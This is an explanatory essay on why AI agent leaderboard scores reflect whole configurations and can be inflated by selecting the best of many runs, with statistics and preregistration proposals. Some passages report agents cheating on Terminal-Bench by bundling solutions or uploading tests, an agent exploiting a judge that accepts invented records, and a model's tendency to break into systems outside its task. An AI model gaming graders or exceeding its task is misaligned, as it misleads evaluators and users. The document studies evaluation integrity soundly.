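# Why leaderboard scores for AI agents can be optimised rather than tested

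## What an AI agent's leaderboard score is made of

An AI agent is a language model together with the software that lets it act over many steps towards a goal, such as repairing a program or booking a flight. Researchers compare agents using benchmarks, which are sets of tasks with a rule for deciding whether an attempt succeeded. A leaderboard is a public table that ranks agents by the share of a benchmark's tasks they solve. People increasingly use these scores to decide which models to deploy, as Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* points out, even though the top places are often only a few percentage points apart.

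An agent's score depends on the model and on many decisions people make around it, often while they can still see scores. If someone tries many setups on the same tasks and publishes the best score, that score is the result of a search, and the agent may well do worse on new tasks. Following a single task all the way to the leaderboard helps show where such a search can happen.

### One task, from prompt to grade

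SWE-bench Verified is a widely used benchmark of 500 programming tasks. SWE-bench, the project behind it, builds each task from a real case on the code-sharing site GitHub in which someone reported a problem (an "issue") and a programmer submitted a change that solved it. The project installs the pre-change version of the program in a Docker image, a packaged copy of a working computer system. Some of the program's tests fail on this version but pass once the programmer's change is applied. Grading relies mainly on these "fail-to-pass" tests.

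Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* describes how this research organisation, which benchmarks many companies' models, runs such a task. The model receives a prompt with the text of the issue, the tools it may use and its budget of tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. It chooses an action, such as running a command or editing a file. The surrounding software carries out the action and returns the output with a reminder of the remaining budget, and the model chooses its next action. A model that passes 2 million newly processed tokens must submit whatever it has. Epoch cuts off network access and deletes all project history later than the issue, because that history contains the human solution. It also tells the model in the prompt not to change the tests, since the original tests will be used for grading and could fail a sensible repair that renamed a function. When the model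 has finished, the tests run on the changed code and the task counts as solved or unsolved.

A run is one attempt at a task, from start to graded result. The environment is the container, with its files, machine resources and network rules. The harness is everything around the model that makes it an agent: prompts, tools, memory, retry rules and control code. Many papers, including Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues' *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), call this a "scaffold". The grader is whatever decides success, which may be a set of tests, a rule, a person or another model. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes the transcript of a run from its outcome. A flight-booking agent may end by writing that it has booked the flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database.

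In a full run, the agent attempts every task in the benchmark. The leaderboard shows the average score across those tasks, which SWE-bench labels "% Resolved". If the agent gets one attempt per task, this average is its pass@1.

### A row measures a whole configuration

An AI agent's leaderboard score measures a configuration, which includes the model, harness, budget and sampling options. For example, the top entry on the leaderboard for version 2.1 of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, is 83.8% ± 1.2%, dated June 2026. Terminal-Bench ran Anthropic's model Fable 5 inside Claude Code, the company's own coding harness, with reasoning effort set to "xhigh" and five attempts per task, at a cost of about $553. The parts of a configuration can't always be cleanly separated. Some harnesses adjust the model's reasoning effort themselves, and an outside evaluator can neither inspect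 nor correct these adjustments, according to Epoch AI's *Terminal-Bench*.

*The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) writes the score as S(m, c, j), where m is the model, c the harness and j the grader. A leaderboard usually fixes c and j, and readers treat the score as a property of m. In the paper's limiting case, the harness makes every important decision and the grader checks only the form of the submission. Any two models that fill in the harness's template equally well then get the same score, and the ranking carries no information about the models. A score therefore supports a claim about a model's ability only if the harness leaves the model to make the decisions the benchmark is meant to measure. Otherwise, it should be reported as a score for the whole system.

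Real cases are milder and can have mundane causes. *The Necessity of a Unified Framework for LLM Agentic Capabilities Evaluation* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that writes a tool command with one comma too many. For the same output, a strict harness records a failed call, while a lenient one removes the comma and continues.

The harness can have a large effect on the score. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) collects figures showing that Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45.9% of tasks on SWE-bench Pro, a harder relative of SWE-bench Verified, in a standard harness and 55.4% in Claude Code. That 9.5-point difference is larger than the 4.9-point spread among six leading models in the standard harness. A comparison of one model in two harnesses is weak evidence for the paper's broader thesis that harnesses often matter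 more than models, but it is enough to show that a leaderboard score should not be credited to the model alone. Safety measurements have the same problem. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) cites preliminary OpenAI experiments which found that a model's measured tendency to break into systems outside its task could fall more than a hundredfold under the production harness and system prompt.

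Zhang and colleagues accept two designs as further evidence for a claim about the model. In the first, evaluators run every model in one specified harness, which gives a clean ranking for that harness. In the second, they test several models in each of several harnesses, then report how much of the variation comes from the models and how much from the harnesses, along with how often two models swap places. SWE-bench uses the first design on its "Bash Only" board, where every model runs in mini-SWE-agent, a deliberately plain harness that the organisers say they do not tune for higher scores. But they warn that results from versions 1 and 2 of mini-SWE-agent are not necessarily comparable, because version 2 changed how models issue commands.

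### The fraction, and the choices inside it

With pass-or-fail grading, the arithmetic of a score is short:

score = successes ÷ counted attempts

People make choices that affect both the numerator and the denominator of the score. The fullest account of these choices is an Epoch AI newsletter post that goes through the benchmarking process stage by stage.

The denominator depends on three of these choices: the tasks, the number of attempts at each, and the exclusions. Epoch AI scores 484 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, because 16 do not run reliably on its machines. OpenAI used 477 for GPT-5, and Anthropic 489 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The effect can be small. Epoch AI calculated that dropping its 16 tasks would move one model's result from 59.9% to 59.8%, though in the worst case the shift could reach 3.2 points. An evaluator may also average several attempts per task or credit a task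 if any attempt succeeds, which is a different and more generous measure. Evaluators must also decide how to treat runs that crash. When Epoch AI compared companies that host models, it retried a failed request up to three times before counting it as a failure. For the scores on its own benchmarking hub, it resolves nearly all such errors before publishing. Both rules are defensible, but they can produce different scores for the same model.

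The prompt, tools and budget affect the numerator of the score because they change what the agent manages to do. Epoch found that four public implementations of GPQA-Diamond, a simple benchmark of 198 multiple-choice science questions, differed in their wording and in their default sampling temperature, which controls how random a model's choices are. When it varied the prompt and temperature for one model, average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, a spread that chance could explain on so few questions. Agent benchmarks are more sensitive to the setup. On SWE-bench Verified, changing the harness, and so both the prompts and the tools, moved GPT-5's score by up to 11% and that of Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese open model, by up to 15%.

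The score also depends on how the evaluator accesses the model. Many companies host the same open models, and Epoch found that some hosts cut answers short or returned nothing. One host gave a model the same reasoning effort whatever level the evaluator had requested. The developer MiniMax reported that scores on a customer-service benchmark differed by 23 percentage points between its own programming interface and the standard one.

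An agent's budget includes the machine it runs on, as well as time, tokens and money. Anthropic ran one Claude model in one harness on the same Terminal-Bench 2.0 tasks under six resource settings, from strict enforcement of each task's recommended memory and processor limits to no limits at all. The success rate was 6 points higher with no limits than with strict enforcement. Up to about three times the recommended resources, the extra room mostly prevented crashes, and changes in the score stayed within noise. Beyond that, the agent began to solve tasks with methods that needed more resources than the strict limits allowed, such as installing large software packages.

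The last component of a score is the version of the grader, because regrading the same work can raise or lower its score. Terminal-Bench now numbers its releases to show whether old results still hold. If the first digit changes, evaluators must rerun the agents; if the second changes, they must regrade old runs; and if only the third changes, old results stand. Version 4.0 removed 8 tasks and repaired 19.

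Someone has to make each of these choices, and none of them is improper. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) calls for reports to give the model version, harness, tool permissions, retry and timeout rules, environment and token use. A reader could rebuild the configuration from that list, but would not learn how many other configurations the team had tried first.

### What the standard error covers

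Suppose an agent solves 350 of 500 tasks, or 70%. How far might that lie from its success rate on tasks of this kind in general? The usual answer is the standard error, which Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, applies to model benchmarks. For a success rate p on n independent pass-or-fail tasks it is

√(p(1 − p) / n)

and here √(0.70 × 0.30 / 500) ≈ 0.0205, or about 2 percentage points. Going 1.96 standard errors either way gives a 95% interval from roughly 66% to 74%. The reasoning treats the 500 tasks as a random draw from a much larger pool. Another draw would have contained a few more easy tasks or a few more hard ones, and the formula gives the typical size of that accident. It also takes in the agent's own luck on a single attempt.

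Luck can change an agent's score considerably. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, made ten full runs of each of twelve configurations on SWE-bench Verified without changing anything between runs. Depending on the configuration, the best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Setting the temperature to zero, which in theory removes the randomness, did not help.

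Repeated attempts average out this luck but not the luck of which tasks are in the benchmark, so it matters which kind a published margin covers. The Terminal-Bench 2.1 score of 83.8% ± 1.2% is an example. The benchmark has 89 tasks, according to Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1*, and five attempts at each make 445. If all 445 attempts had been at separate tasks, the standard error would be about 1.7 points, and with only 89 tasks it must be at least that large. The published margin of 1.2 points is smaller, so it cannot include the luck of task selection. Snorkel AI likewise describes the margin on version 4.0 as run-to-run variance.

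The formula can also understate the standard error, because it assumes that tasks are independent. The tasks in SWE-bench Verified come from only 12 software projects, and an agent that does badly on one project may fail many of that project's tasks. Miller found that accounting for such grouping tripled the standard error on a reading test in which many questions shared a passage.

Small leads are also hard to interpret. On September 1, 2026, Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* board ranked Claude Opus 5 first with 97.0% and DeepSeek V4 Pro second with 96.4%, both run in mini-SWE-agent. The gap is three of the 500 tasks, and each score has a standard error of about 0.8 points. Because both models attempted the same tasks, it is better to compare them task by task, as Miller recommends, but that requires more than the two totals.

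The formula also doesn't account for choices made after seeing the results. This is a larger gap, and no refinement of the formula closes it. Suppose one team writes a single prompt, runs the 500 tasks once and gets 70%. A second team tries thirty prompts on the same 500 tasks and publishes the best score, also 70%. The formula gives both teams the same standard error of 2 points, because it uses only p and n. But the second team picked its score for being high, so the score probably reflects some good luck as well as a good prompt. The standard error describes only chance in the sample of tasks, for a configuration and a counting rule fixed beforehand.

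### Who ran the agent, and who could see the tasks

To find out whether a search took place, a reader can start by checking who produced the score. Sometimes the leaderboard's organisers run the agent. A member of the Terminal-Bench team ran and verified the results on the 2.1 board, and SWE-bench marks entries that its team ran or checked directly. In other cases, the submitter runs the agent and sends in the results. Developers also publish scores in their own announcements, and Epoch AI acknowledges that these "might be cherry-picked". To counter this, Epoch adds results from its own runs and from independent leaderboards, which are published whatever the result.

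Some submitter-run scores have been unreliable for cruder reasons too. Terminal-Bench's *leaderboard integrity update* lists an agent that carried encrypted solutions inside its program file and another whose setup uploaded each task's test folder, which its makers said was an accident. The organisers removed both and now require a full record of every successful run, which a model checks for shortcuts.

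Such checks catch cheating, but they don't catch a developer who spent weeks adjusting a harness on the benchmark's tasks and then submitted an honest run of the best-scoring version. A rerun by the organisers wouldn't catch this either, because it would measure the same version again. Selection can also happen after submission. On its Terminal-Bench pages, Epoch AI charts every pairing of model and harness it has, but its leaderboard lists only the best pairing for each model.

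How far a developer can optimise a score depends on whether the tasks are public. *Tencent WorkBuddy Bench* (2026) describes a benchmark whose tasks, tests and reference solutions are all public, so anyone can rerun a task and audit a score. Its software adds the grading material only after the agent has finished, so the agent can't see the tests during a run, but the developer can read them at any time. SWE-bench lets anyone grade most of its task sets themselves, as often as they like, and only the Multimodal set is graded through the organisers' service.

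Held-out tasks, which are not used to choose or tune the configuration, leave less room to raise a score by searching over configurations. *EvoPolicyGym* (2026), a benchmark in which agents improve a control program by trial and error, gives each agent 128 practice episodes in an environment and keeps two sets hidden, with 16 cases for validation and 32 held-out cases. The drawback is that outsiders cannot check the hidden cases for mistakes, which are common in agent benchmarks. Terminal-Bench 2.1, for example, had to repair 28 of its 89 tasks.

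## Exploring with a benchmark and testing with a benchmark

People use benchmarks for two purposes. A developer uses one to find out what works, by trying a prompt, looking at the score and trying another. A buyer or researcher uses one to check a claim, for example that an agent solves about 70% of programming tasks of a certain kind. Once a developer has kept whatever changes raised the score on a set of tasks, those tasks no longer provide an independent check of such a claim.

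An exploratory score comes from tasks that also helped someone choose the configuration, the task set or the counting rule (how many attempts to allow and which runs to leave out). In a confirmatory test, the evaluators use held-out tasks and fix the claim, configuration, tasks and counting rule before they see the test's results. Suppose a team tunes a prompt on 500 tasks, freezes it and runs the same 500 again. The new score no longer includes the lucky runs that helped lead the team to choose the prompt, but it is still exploratory because the team used those tasks to make the choice.

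Lange, Wilcke and colleagues (2025), in *On "confirmatory" methodological research in statistics and related fields*, set a similar condition for studies of statistical and computational methods: a hypothesis should at least be tested on different data from the data that suggested it. They also treat exploration and confirmation as the ends of a continuum. This view suits leaderboards because a team may tune its prompt on a benchmark but accept the organisers' tasks and counting rule. Its score is then exploratory only with respect to the prompt.

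### Where the distinction comes from

Much of the modern discussion comes from psychology. In *False-Positive Psychology*, Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011) had students listen to either the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" or an instrumental track and then give their date of birth. After adjusting for the ages of the students' fathers, they found that the students who had heard the Beatles were almost a year and a half younger than the others. The result passed the usual test of statistical significance, which is meant to give a false alarm only 5% of the time when there is no effect.

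A song can't change anyone's age. Everything in the first version of the report was true, but it left out a third song and most of the dozen things the researchers had asked about. It also left out that they had checked the results after roughly every ten students, and that the difference was not significant without the adjustment for the father's age.

Simmons and colleagues call such open decisions "researcher degrees of freedom". They simulated experiments with no real effect and counted how often a researcher would still find a significant one. Letting the researcher choose between two outcome measures and their average raised the false-alarm rate from 5% to 9.5%. Letting the researcher add participants when the first analysis found nothing significant raised it to 7.7%. Combining these two freedoms with two others raised it to 60.7%.

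A researcher doesn't have to try many analyses to get into this trouble, as Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The garden of forking paths*, showed. Write y for the data, φ for the choices about how to analyse them, and T for the result. Three of the procedures they distinguish are:

- T(y; φ): the researcher settles φ before seeing y.
- T(y; φ(y)): the researcher runs one analysis, but would have run a different one if the data had looked different.
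- T(y; φ_best(y)): the researcher runs many analyses and reports the best, which people call "fishing".

Gelman and Loken think many researchers run a single analysis shaped by the data, and take any criticism of it as an accusation of fishing for results. One of their examples is a study reporting that women at peak fertility were three times more likely to wear red or pink. The researchers combined the two colours, but a pattern in either colour alone would also have fit their theory.

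The same thing can happen after one full run of an agent benchmark. Suppose twenty attempts time out, and the team reasonably concludes that its servers were slow and drops those attempts. The team has calculated only one score, but it would not have questioned the servers if the agent had passed most of those tasks anyway.

In *An Agenda for Purely Confirmatory Research* (2012), Eric-Jan Wagenmakers and colleagues proposed that researchers publicly register their planned analyses before seeing the data, and that only those analyses be called "confirmatory". Researchers could still do any other analyses if they called them exploratory.

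The order of events matters because, as the philosopher Deborah Mayo argues in *Statistical Inference as Severe Testing* (2018), data support a claim only if the method had a real chance of exposing the claim's flaws. Mayo (2025), in *Severe Testing*, gives two conditions. The data must agree with the claim, and it must be highly probable that the claim would not have passed so well if it were false. A team that intends to keep changing its prompt until the score reaches 70% may well get there even if the agent would solve only 66% of new tasks. The score then agrees with the claim that the agent solves 70% of tasks, but the procedure was likely to produce that score even if the claim was false.

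Mayo's main example is a model that researchers at Duke University built to predict which chemotherapy would help which patient. Over 100 patients signed up for trials based on it. A student later revealed that the developers had removed over half of the samples and kept those that fitted the model best. Outside researchers who kept the training and test data separate found its predictions no better than chance.

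### The argument, premise by premise

Applied to a leaderboard score, the reasoning runs as follows:

1. Several configurations or counting rules were available.
2. The team chose among them using scores on the same tasks.
3. The best of several noisy scores tends to overstate what its configuration would achieve afresh.
4. A claim about an agent's capability concerns fresh tasks.

Therefore, the score alone does not validate the claim.

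Developers of agents can hardly deny that they had several configurations to choose from. *LLM Personas as a Substitute for Field Experiments in Method Benchmarking* (2025) describes benchmarking as a loop in which a developer picks a configuration, submits it, sees some feedback and picks again. Having alternatives does no harm in itself, because a developer who ignores the feedback or submits only once is not searching, however many options there are.

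A team may have chosen its harness without using scores from the tasks on which it reports results. It may have tuned the harness on a different benchmark or taken it unchanged from an earlier product, though outsiders can rarely check. A benchmark can also influence the design of a harness even if the team never runs its tasks. Lange and colleagues point out that someone who knows a dataset's characteristics or its published results may unintentionally design a method around them. With a public agent benchmark, every developer can read which kinds of harness have done well.

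Lange and colleagues also surveyed 115 biostatistics articles that evaluated statistical methods. Of these, 106 introduced at least one of the methods they evaluated, and only one article stated explicit hypotheses. Herrmann, Lange and colleagues (2024) make a similar criticism of machine learning, a field closer to AI agents, in the position paper *Why We Must Rethink Empirical Research in Machine Learning*. They argue that most experiments in the field are exploratory, although researchers present them as confirmatory.

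Publishing the highest of several noisy scores tends to overstate performance, but how much depends on the circumstances. Suppose two prompts would each solve 70% of new tasks but score 69% and 72% on one benchmark. A team that always publishes the higher number will overstate the true rate on average, though not every time. If one harness solves 80% of tasks and all the others 40%, it would have won anyway, and its score is hardly inflated. Gelman and Loken likewise concede that multiple comparisons matter little when real differences and samples are large and measurement error is small. Those conditions rarely hold at the top of a leaderboard, where entries are often a few points apart.

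"Noise" here also includes chance in which tasks the benchmark includes. A prompt hint about one software project's odd test setup may help in every rerun on these tasks but be useless on any other project. The size of the bias depends on how many configurations the team tried and how much they differed, as the next section shows.

Fresh tasks matter because a person who says that an agent can repair software usually means software in general, since the benchmark's own bugs have already been repaired. Someone who only needs a particular list of problems solved can reject this premise and treat the score as a count of finished work. Herrmann and colleagues raise the deeper difficulty that nobody has defined the population from which a benchmark's datasets come, so it is unclear how far any result carries over to other datasets. This limits confirmatory tests too, but it doesn't strengthen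 the case for an exploratory score.

The conclusion includes the word "alone" because the claim may still be true and other evidence may support it. Mayo allows that the same data can sometimes both suggest a claim and test it stringently. Suppose a team publishes the scores of all thirty prompts it tried, and the worst is 64%. The claim that the agent solves more than half of such tasks has then passed a fairly hard test, because the team could not have hidden a failure by choosing among the prompts. Mayo also warns that fixing a claim in advance doesn't rule out bias. For instance, a team could commit beforehand to an easy set of tasks.

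Some Bayesian statisticians object to this whole line of thought because they think the strength of evidence depends only on how probable the observed data are under each of two rival hypotheses. Van Dongen, Sprenger and Wagenmakers accept that this measure stays the same whether or not the test was severe. Mayo replies that, by this measure, a claim can have strong evidence even if nobody has seriously looked for its flaws.

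The dispute matters less for leaderboards than it seems to, because a Bayesian who had all thirty scores and expected most prompts to do about equally well would also adjust the top score down towards the rest. A reader who sees only the top score can't make that adjustment, so both sides have reason to ask for a record of the prompts tried and their scores.

None of the four premises involves intent. Simmons and colleagues blame unclear rules combined with a wish for good results, and Herrmann and colleagues blame a general lack of awareness and the pressure to publish. A developer who spends a week fixing whatever makes an agent fail is doing ordinary engineering, but the resulting score is still exploratory.

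### Vaccaro's catalogue and template

Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, brings these ideas to AI agents. The paper is about behavioural experiments, in which researchers put agents through economic games or moral dilemmas as if they were human participants. Vaccaro lists 31 choices that a researcher could adjust after seeing results, in seven groups:

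| Group | Examples of choices |
|---|---|
| Agent selection | model version, sampling settings, token and time limits |
| Scaffolding and environment | memory, tools, number of agents |
| Prompts | wording, worked examples, order of instructions |
| Experimental design | which tasks to use, how many samples to take |
| Response processing | parsing rules, retries, handling of refusals |
| Analysis | outcome measure, averaging method, exclusions |
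| Reporting | which models or prompts to mention, undisclosed pilot studies |

A researcher choosing among 12 prompts, three models and four temperature settings can run 144 versions of one experiment, and a published paper typically describes one of them.

Vaccaro ran a simulation on anchoring, the tendency of an initial number to pull later estimates towards it. The design crossed nine models, three system prompts, three distances between the anchor and a reasonable answer, three ways of presenting the anchor, five questions and two rules for outliers, giving 2,430 specifications. For each one, Vaccaro computed an index that is zero when the anchor has no effect and positive when estimates move towards it. Human studies typically find values between 0.3 and 0.6. Vaccaro's results ranged from strongly negative, with estimates moving away from the anchor, to above 1.0.

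A researcher could therefore report human-like anchoring, no anchoring or reverse anchoring, each from a defensible setup. They could even pick three models from different companies that gave similar results and present them as a robustness check. Vaccaro calls the simulation illustrative. Each specification covers only one model and one question, so part of the spread comes from real differences between models and questions. The range shows how much room researchers have to select results, but it is little evidence of how often they do so.

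Vaccaro proposes that researchers preregister their studies, using a template made for agents. Before collecting data, they publicly commit to a dated plan that gives the exact model version, the sampling settings, the limits on tokens, time and retries, and the full text of every prompt. They label each analysis as confirmatory or exploratory. For a confirmatory analysis, they fix the outcome measure, the statistical test, the rule for interpreting it and how they will handle refused or malformed answers. If a model does the grading, they also fix its version and prompt.

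In the template, researchers also report how many prompts they tried, which models they tested during development, and whether early results shaped their hypotheses. In Vaccaro's view, trying fifteen prompts is legitimate, but readers need to know about it because the researchers may have chosen the final prompt for producing the pattern they expected. Researchers who plan to check several prompts or models must list them all beforehand and report them all afterwards.

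A plan can have stages if it includes the rule for changing the method. For example, the rule might be to add 500 tokens of context if accuracy in a pilot falls below 20%. The researchers also confirm that data collection has not begun and state which outputs and code they will share. They may depart from the plan if they disclose and justify the change.

Horton and colleagues, whom Vaccaro quotes, see little benefit in preregistering an experiment that costs a dollar and takes thirty seconds. Vaccaro answers that such cheap, fast experiments let researchers run a long search that nobody else can see. Sharing the code for the final experiment doesn't solve this problem, because others can repeat that experiment but can't tell what the researchers tried and abandoned.

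A harder objection is that researchers could explore widely and then preregister only the setup that worked. Vaccaro relies on the disclosed search history to address this, and admits that dishonest people can lie about it. Benchmarks have an advantage because their organisers can keep some tasks unseen, while behavioural experiments often have no test set to hold back. Developers can then search as widely as they like and register the best setup, because good luck on the tasks they searched on won't help it on the unseen ones.

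### How far fixed tasks protect a benchmark

Vaccaro regards ordinary machine-learning benchmarks as less exposed to optimisation than behavioural experiments because, although the benchmarks are easy to rerun, their fixed test sets and standard metrics leave researchers fewer choices. That view is reasonable for a program that sorts a fixed set of images into categories, because researchers can adjust little besides the model itself.

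It is much less reasonable for agents. A fixed task list determines which tasks count, and a fixed grader determines what success means. But the first three groups in Vaccaro's catalogue, which cover the model, its scaffolding and its prompts, contain 15 of the 31 choices, and a fixed task list settles none of them. Researchers can usually choose how to handle retries too. As Epoch AI's results for GPT-5 showed, changing the harness alone can change a score considerably. Vaccaro supports this view in reply to another objection, noting that researchers can tune prompts and models until performance "looks good", even when the aim is only prediction.

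Cost somewhat limits how many configurations people can try. The leading Terminal-Bench 2.1 entry cost about $553, so fifty configurations at that price would cost nearly $28,000. That is a lot for a student but probably not for a company, and anyone can reduce the cost by screening candidates with one attempt per task instead of five.

The exemption holds best where organisers fix the harness as well as the tasks, as on SWE-bench's "Bash Only" board, because submitters have little left to search over. Without such rules, even conventional benchmarks are easier to optimise than they look. Herrmann and colleagues cite a comparison of methods for predicting patient survival in which changing the datasets, the metric and the way of averaging could give any method almost any rank.

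### Three other ways a score can mislead

Search is easy to confuse with contamination, which occurs when a benchmark's tasks or answers were in the model's training data. Contamination can raise the score of a configuration that nobody has tuned, and a team may not know about it. In both cases the score is likely to fall on new tasks, so the fall alone doesn't show the cause. Running an untuned configuration of the same model on the old and new tasks can help separate the two. If the new tasks are equally hard, the untuned score should also fall if contamination contributed to the drop, but not if tuning alone caused it.

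An agent can also exploit a faulty grader. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* examined a data-collection benchmark whose automatic judge checked the form of a submission but never compared its values with the right answers. Invented records got the same score as correct ones, 0.987 out of 1, and an empty data file with tidy supporting documents got 0.648. An agent that exploited this judge would score just as well on new tasks, so a confirmatory test with the same judge would not catch the problem. A developer who keeps whichever prompt scores best may also exploit such a flaw unknowingly, for example by selecting a prompt that asks for tidy documents.

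A benchmark can also measure the wrong thing, even if nobody has tuned or cheated. On the same benchmark, Claude and Kimi, a Chinese model, both averaged 97.5 out of 100, and a rule-based program with no language model in it scored 96.8, so the score can't mainly measure the skill of a language model. Herrmann and colleagues discuss this as a problem of validity, which is whether a measurement captures what it is supposed to capture. Preregistration would make the 97.5 a trustworthy estimate of performance on such tasks under such a judge, but it wouldn't make it any clearer what the score means.

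### What an exploratory score does support

If the grader is sound, an exploratory score proves that some setup solved these tasks. Earlier failures with other setups don't change that, because a program that was repaired still works. One success is enough to refute the claim that no agent built on this model can solve the tasks. Evaluators who want to know the most a model can do therefore deliberately search for the best setup, a practice known as elicitation.

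An exploratory score is also a good reason to run a test. Lange and colleagues describe exploratory research as a way to avoid missing anything that might work, and confirmatory research as a way to weed out what only seemed to work. A developer choosing which of thirty prompts to develop further can sensibly start with the highest-scoring one, even if its lead is partly luck.

The score is much weaker evidence for a success rate on new tasks, a narrow lead over a rival or an explanation of why the setup did well. To establish one of these, a team needs a more specific hypothesis than that its agent is better. *Best Practices For Empirical Meta-Algorithmic Research* (2025) lists that hypothesis among the common pitfalls and recommends that researchers specify where, how and why a method works. For an agent, the claim might be that a new memory tool raises the share of unseen repair tasks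 solved by at least five points, with the same model and budget, because the agent stops rereading files. This claim could turn out to be false, and the team can write it down before anyone runs the tasks.

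## How keeping the best of several scores inflates it

The best of several noisy scores is biased upward, which statisticians call the selection effect or the winner's curse. The size of the bias depends on how many configurations the team tried, how noisy each score was, and how strongly the scores were correlated.

### A formula for the bias

Suppose a team tries k configurations, each of which would solve the same share p of new tasks. Because of chance, each measured score misses p by a random amount with standard deviation s, the standard error of the score. If these errors are independent and follow the bell-shaped normal distribution, the score of configuration i is p + s·Zᵢ, where Zᵢ is a random number with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The highest score is then p plus s times the largest of the k random numbers. Write c(k) for the average size of that largest number:

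| Configurations tried, k | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 27 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| c(k) | 0 | 0.56 | 1.16 | 1.54 | 2.00 | 2.25 | 2.51 |

If a team tries only one configuration, its score is unbiased, because luck is as likely to lower it as to raise it. If the team tries several and keeps the best score, the upward bias grows quickly over the first few tries and slowly after that.

Scores on the same benchmark are rarely independent. Let r be the correlation between any two of them, from 0 for unrelated errors to 1 for identical ones. Each error then splits into a shared part, s·√r·Z₀, and a separate part, s·√(1 − r)·Zᵢ. The shared part raises or lowers all the scores equally, so it can't affect which one wins, and on average it is zero. Only the separate parts give the winner its advantage:

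expected best score − p ≈ c(k) · s · √(1 − r)

If an agent's true success rate is 70% on a benchmark of 500 tasks, s is about 2.05 points. The best of ten independent tries will exceed the true rate by 1.54 × 2.05 ≈ 3.2 points on average, so the team will typically publish about 73%. If the scores correlate at r = 0.8, √(1 − r) is about 0.45 and the average excess falls to 1.4 points. With 89 tasks, the size of Terminal-Bench 2.1, and the same true rate, the average excess would be 7.5 points for ten independent tries and 3.3 points for ten tries correlated at 0.8.

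*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) proves that, for independent scores, the bias arises even if the scores don't follow a bell curve. Let F(x) be the chance that one score is at most x. The chance that all k scores are at most x is F(x)^k, which is smaller than F(x) unless F(x) is 0 or 1. The best score therefore tends to be higher than a single score, and the average difference is the area between F(x) and F(x)^k, ∫(F(x) − F(x)^k)dx.

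### Why scores on the same tasks correlate

If the 500 tasks in a benchmark happen to include many easy ones, two configurations tested on them both score well.

An agent that always solves 60% of tasks, never solves 20%, and has an even chance on each of the remaining 20% has a true success rate of 70%. If a team runs it twice on the same 500 tasks, the results can differ only on the roughly 100 tasks where the outcome is uncertain. In the formula for the standard error, p(1 − p) is 0.21. Of this, 0.05 comes from luck on the uncertain tasks (0.2 × 0.25) and 0.16 from which tasks are in the benchmark. The correlation between the two runs is therefore 0.16/0.21, or about 0.76. The standard error from luck alone is √(0.05/500), or 1 point, so a team that published the best of ten runs would gain about 1.5 points.

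These invented numbers are realistic. If each run has 1 point of separate error, the best and worst of ten runs should differ by about 3.1 points. Bjarnason and colleagues ran unchanged configurations ten times and found differences of 2.2 to 6.0 points. A team that published the best of the ten would gain roughly half that difference, or 1.1 to 3.0 points.

Different prompts usually correlate less than repeated runs of one prompt, because a prompt may happen to suit some of the benchmark's tasks.

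### When some configurations really are better

Now suppose the configurations are no longer equally good, and their true success rates have standard deviation t. Let u = s·√(1 − r) be the standard deviation of the error that is separate for each configuration. If the true rates and these separate errors are normally distributed, the measured scores have standard deviation √(t² + u²), leaving aside the error they share. The best of k scores will be about c(k)·√(t² + u²) above the average configuration's true rate. On average, luck accounts for only a fraction u²/(t² + u²) of that lead.

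For example, if t is 2 points and u is 0.92 points, as on the 500 tasks with a correlation of 0.8, the best of ten scores will be about 3.4 points above the average configuration's score. Of these, 2.8 points are a real advantage and 0.6 are luck. Real differences between configurations raise the published score but reduce the bias, because noise has less influence on which configuration wins.

A buyer who uses exactly the winning configuration will get the 2.8 points. But the score can still mislead someone comparing models. If one developer publishes its best score from ten prompts and a rival with an equally good model publishes the score from its only prompt, the first developer's model will look 3.4 points better on average.

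### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

The best-known evidence of this kind of selection comes from Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard for chatbots, not agents. In each comparison, called a battle, a visitor writes a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The operators turn the votes into ratings using the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that model i beats model j is 1/(1 + e^(βⱼ − βᵢ)), where β is a model's strength. On the Arena's scale, a model rated 50 points above its opponent should win about 57% of their battles.

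Singh and colleagues assembled records of 2 million battles and 243 models. These records left out private tests of unreleased models, so the researchers also collected 5,864 battles from the Arena between January and March 2025. They asked each anonymous model what it was and who had trained it. These questions were unlikely to affect the ratings, because the Arena discards votes in which a model reveals its identity.

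"The Leaderboard Illusion" identified 27 private variants that Meta tested on Chatbot Arena before releasing Llama 4, along with 10 from Google, 7 from Amazon and none from academic labs. Providers didn't have to publish the scores of the variants they dropped. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard, and they disclosed this.

Singh and colleagues simulated a family of variants with an average rating of 1200 to estimate how much a provider could gain by keeping only the best. When the provider tested 20 variants, its rating rose by about 50 points. In another simulation, a weaker family overtook a stronger one because its provider chose from several variants while the rival submitted only one.

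They also submitted two identical copies of Cohere's model Aya Vision 8B to the real Arena. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

Chance could easily produce the 17-point difference between the identical copies. Their 95% intervals extend about 21 points each way, which implies a standard error of about 11 points. Two scores for the same model with that much error would differ by about 12 points on average. This noise was enough to move one copy past four rivals, and a provider who could hide the lower score would keep the higher ranking.

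### The operators' reply

Arena, which runs the leaderboard, replied that its testing policy had been public since March 2024 and that any provider could test as many variants as capacity allowed. It also pointed out that the intervals of the two identical copies overlapped, so there was no evidence that the copies differed. That is correct, but keeping the best of several scores inflates the result even when the variants are equally good, because each score includes noise. The difference between the identical copies' scores shows how much noise there is.

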